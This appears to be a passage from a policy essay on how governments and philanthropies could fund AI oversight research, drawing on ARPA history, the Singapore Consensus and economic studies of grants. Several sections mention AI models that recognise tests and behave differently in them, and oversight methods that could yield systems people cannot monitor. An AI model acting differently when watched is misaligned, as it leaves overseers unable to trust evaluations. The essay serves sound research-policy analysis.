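The most useful advice is about when not to spend. Proving that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would be extremely expensive today, but AI could suddenly make it affordable. IFP therefore suggests measuring progress and fixing slow government purchasing now, so that officials can act as soon as the price falls. ARIA's cancelled £18 million award shows how easily a funder can start too early.

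IFP argues that governments can steer technology, citing the Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months. AI oversight lacks the clear finished product that both projects had, since a tool that works on this year's agents may fail on next year's.

### What researchers agree is needed

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research is a more detailed guide for funders choosing projects, but it provides no funding itself. After a meeting in May, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote it with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading American and Chinese AI companies.

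Several of its priorities concern oversight. AI companies now use AI to supervise other AI, so the contributors want research on whether the supervising systems can be trusted. They want models' written reasoning to stay honest and readable, and they want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. They also want outside authorities to be able to find out how companies use their most advanced models internally.

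The contributors are unusually frank about spillover. They write that scalable oversight, which includes debate and other methods for supervising an AI more capable than its overseer, is "not uniquely useful for safety", because a company could use the same methods to build systems that people cannot monitor. They also warn against describing research as safety work when it brings no net benefit to safety. Many of the contributors work on these methods, so their statements are good evidence that the problem is real, but they do not estimate its size.

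Like Mitchell and colleagues, a companion report on AI agents warns about overseers who approve every step without reading it. It recommends that people make decisions only at certain points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is. Anthropic found that experienced users let its agents act without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. This is encouraging if they interrupt at the right moments, but the frequency of interruptions doesn't show whether they do.

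The contributors did not agree on how to rank their priorities, which leaves much of the choice to funders, as the 1961 study left it to Licklider. A list that a hundred people can accept may also omit an idea as unexpected as time-sharing was.

### Public, philanthropic and private money

*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $1 billion, Coefficient Giving's expected minimum for the year, in about 20 hours, and the Alignment Project's £27 million in about 45 minutes. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that investors paid about $81 billion for shares in Anthropic.

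The US government is also spending heavily on AI, but not mainly on oversight. Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants, reports in *Pentagon AI Budget Hits $13 Billion* that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for fiscal 2026.

These figures measure different things, so nobody should add them up or treat one as a share of another.

| Sum | What it measures | What it does not show |
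| --- | --- | --- |
| About $36 million | The Alignment Project's first round of grants | Other British spending on AI safety |
| More than $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 | How much grantees will spend that year, or how much is for oversight tools |
| $13.4 billion | The Pentagon's request for AI and autonomous systems | What Congress approved, or how much is for research |
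| About $108 billion | Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter | Buildings, electricity, salaries and other suppliers' chips, or what customers use the chips for |
| About $81 billion | The price investors paid for Anthropic's shares in its base offering | Yearly spending, or how the company divides it between agents and safety |

Estimates of safety funding vary with what people count. IFP estimated funding for technical research on misuse and misalignment at about $100 million a year, while Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million in 2024 under a broader definition that includes security and training.

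IPTO never outspent the computer industry. IBM spent about $5 billion on its System/360 computers in the 1960s, mostly on factories and the machines themselves. IPTO's influence came from paying for research on interactive computing and AI that companies mostly avoided. Today, by contrast, companies lead research on AI itself and employ many of the people who work on its safety.

A small funder can still lead in a neglected area. An oversight trial that paid 400 professionals $500 each would cost $200,000 in fees, well within the range of an Alignment Project grant. Companies have some reason to run such trials on their own products, but less reason to publish bad results.

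### Can money move researchers?

A grant steers research only if it gets people to work on something they otherwise wouldn't. The economist Kyle Myers studied this in "The Elasticity of Science" (2020), using grant competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health asked for research on particular topics. He compared those topics with scientists' earlier work to see how much funding it took to change what they studied. Even a small change took a substantial amount. But the targeted competitions also attracted more productive scientists, which may have made up for the extra cost.

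Medical researchers may need new laboratories and samples to change topic, so the cost could be lower in AI. The result still suggests asking researchers to switch to topics close to their own. The Alignment Project does this by paying economists to apply the theory of incentives to AI. Licklider avoided most of the cost by funding researchers who already wanted to do the work he had in mind.

More money also does not immediately produce more researchers. In a 1998 paper, the economist Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised the wages of American scientists and engineers, especially in fields related to defence. He estimated that ignoring this effect could make research funding look 30 to 50 per cent more effective than it was. Coefficient Giving roughly tripled its commitments in a year and says there are more promising projects than people to do them, so some of its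 money is probably raising salaries. Higher pay may still be worthwhile if it keeps people in safety research when AI companies try to hire them.

Public money can also attract private money. "The Intellectual Spoils of War?", by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, used data on industries in wealthy countries and on French companies. It found that when public research funding for an industry rose by 10 per cent, private research spending rose by about 5 per cent. Because governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing, the paper looked at changes in research funding that came from defence spending, which depends more on wars and politics.

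That result is hard to apply to AI. If companies spend P dollars on research for every public dollar, it implies that one more public dollar attracts about 0.5 × P private dollars. That is a believable $2 when P is 4, but $500 when P is 1,000, which nobody should expect from a grant for oversight tools. The study covered industries in which governments paid for a meaningful share of research, so it provides little evidence about AI, where they pay for almost none. It also measured how much private research was done, not what it was for, so private money attracted by a grant for oversight tools could still go to autonomous agents.

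### Purchasing

Governments can also influence technology as customers. The Air Force needed SAGE's computers to respond immediately and store data reliably, so it paid for real-time computing and magnetic-core memory, and both spread through the computer industry. A government today could refuse to buy an AI agent unless the supplier showed how many of its mistakes ordinary staff could catch.

The Air Force, however, was the only American customer for a national air-defence system. AI companies have many customers and could ignore a demanding one. Governments have more power over suppliers of military AI, but that is also where they most want autonomy. Officials would also need a reliable test of the result. Operation Warp Speed could reward companies for a working vaccine because regulators already knew how to test whether one worked.

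### Shared tests

When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, it avoided repeating its earlier dispute by agreeing on the tests in advance. ARIA plans something similar for Scaling Trust: a competition called the Arena, which will test teams' tools with open-ended tasks and deliberate attacks.

Oversight is harder to score than speech recognition. A recording has a correct transcript, and a speech recogniser works the same way whether or not it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI models now recognise tests and behave differently in them, which has already made some safety evaluations unreliable. Human overseers also improve with practice or get tired, so a tool's score from one afternoon may not hold later. Test organisers would have to keep testing new people, keep changing the planted errors, and keep some of the errors secret so that developers can't train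 agents to avoid only those.

### Access to models and computing power

ARPA gave its researchers some of the best computers in the world and later a network to share them. Between 1981 and 1995, the federal government still paid for 59 to 76 per cent of university computer scientists' research equipment each year, according to the National Research Council.

Outside safety researchers now get much less. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* describes a free service with 80 A100 chips, a type Nvidia introduced in 2020, whereas leading companies train models on clusters of more than 100,000 newer chips. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits to work on models that anyone can download. One of its suggested projects is to test whether training can make a model better at defending computers without making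 it much better at attacking them. That would come close to measuring spillover directly, though for cybersecurity instead of oversight.

A philanthropy can pay for more computing power, but that cannot replace access to the most advanced AI models. ARPA's researchers could work with the most advanced computers because ARPA had bought them, whereas AI companies now keep their strongest models in-house and decide who may study them. Outsiders usually need a law or an agreement with the company to examine an internal model.

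### Training people

Training may have been ARPA's most lasting contribution, though other federal agencies helped. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995.

A new safety researcher can now just as easily take a job making agents more capable. Resolution says it pays well above the usual level for non-profits and universities but will not match the equity leading AI companies offer. There is also less time to train people. A doctorate takes about five years, and Coefficient Giving is preparing for the possibility of transformative AI within the next few years. Short courses for mathematicians, programmers and experienced auditors would produce overseers sooner, and auditors' habit of distrusting records is useful whichever AI model produced them.

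### Regulation that creates demand

ARPA did not regulate anyone. The nearest precedent in Cold War defense work is the rule that no one person could launch a nuclear-armed Bomarc missile. Engineers had to design for that rule whether or not it made the missile easier to use. But the government owned the missiles and could keep them on the ground, whereas a regulator has to enforce its rules on private companies in a fast-changing market.

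Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a rule for AI. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their decisions and stop them. This could create demand for oversight tools among companies that would not otherwise buy them. But it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and a company could provide a stop button when its staff are too busy or too trusting to use it.

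A stronger rule would make companies report how many planted errors their overseers catch in normal working conditions. Companies would then have a reason to buy tools that help overseers catch more. Regulators could not write such a rule until researchers had agreed on how to run the test, but a government or philanthropy could afford to fund that work now.
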